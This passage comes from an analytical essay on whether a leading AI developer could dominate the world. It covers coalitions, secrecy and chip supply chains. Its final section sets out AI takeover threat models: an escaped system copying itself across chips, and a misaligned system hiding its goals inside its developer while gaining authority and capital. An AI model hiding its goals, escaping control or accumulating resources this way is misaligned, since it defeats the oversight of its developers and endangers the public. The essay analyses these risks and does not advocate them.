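RAND's model leaves out alliances, which are the most obvious response to a leader with less than half of the world's resources. Suppose the leader does 40% of AI research and three rivals do 20% each. If the rivals share everything with one another and nothing with the leader, they can build on 60% of the world's research while the leader can build on only 40%. But if one member leaks the shared research, the leader can use all of the world's research while the coalition still has only 60%. The coalition therefore also has to keep its research secret, which is harder for three organisations than for one.

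Kokotajlo thinks such coalitions would be harder to form than trade alliances, because AI research depends heavily on a few talented people talking to each other in person. Christiano disagrees about what the research depends on. If that is mainly chips, energy and data, which many countries supply, a coalition would look much like the ordinary world economy, and the leader would lose a great deal by being outside it.

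There are some reasons to expect a lead in AI to shrink and others to expect it to grow. The supply chain for advanced chips runs through several countries, so a few of them could slow a leader considerably by refusing to sell. But states seldom unite against the most powerful one, even though the second to tenth most powerful could nearly always defeat it together. They have quarrels of their own, and each would rather leave the effort to the others.

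### When the leader is an AI system

The discussion so far has treated the leader as a company or state whose AI does what it is told, which RAND's model explicitly assumes. Rendall and colleagues argue that any analysis is seriously incomplete if it ignores possible loss of control, because a superintelligence that escaped human control could itself become the dominant power.

Such a system could copy itself, so the number of copies would depend on how many chips it could use. The copies might also cooperate more easily than the members of a human coalition, if they had the same goals. But the system would start with no legal authority, property or allies. If it escaped with the use of 1,000 chips and its developer had a million, it would have to double its resources relative to the developer's about ten times to catch up. At one doubling every three months, that would take about two and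 a half years, during which people could find it and shut it down.

A system that hid its goals and stayed with its developer would start from a much stronger position. It could already be running on the developer's million chips, and customers and officials would be taking its advice. This is largely the case Kokotajlo had in mind. He thought a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with those of its builders, might conquer the world from within the leading project, though he didn't expect a human group to do so. The arguments about authority and capital are less reassuring in this case, because people would be letting the system use both.

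The forces that close leads would also work differently if the leading model were misaligned. A rival government that stole the model would narrow the leading company's lead, but unless the government noticed the problem and retrained the model, the misaligned system would have copies on both sides.
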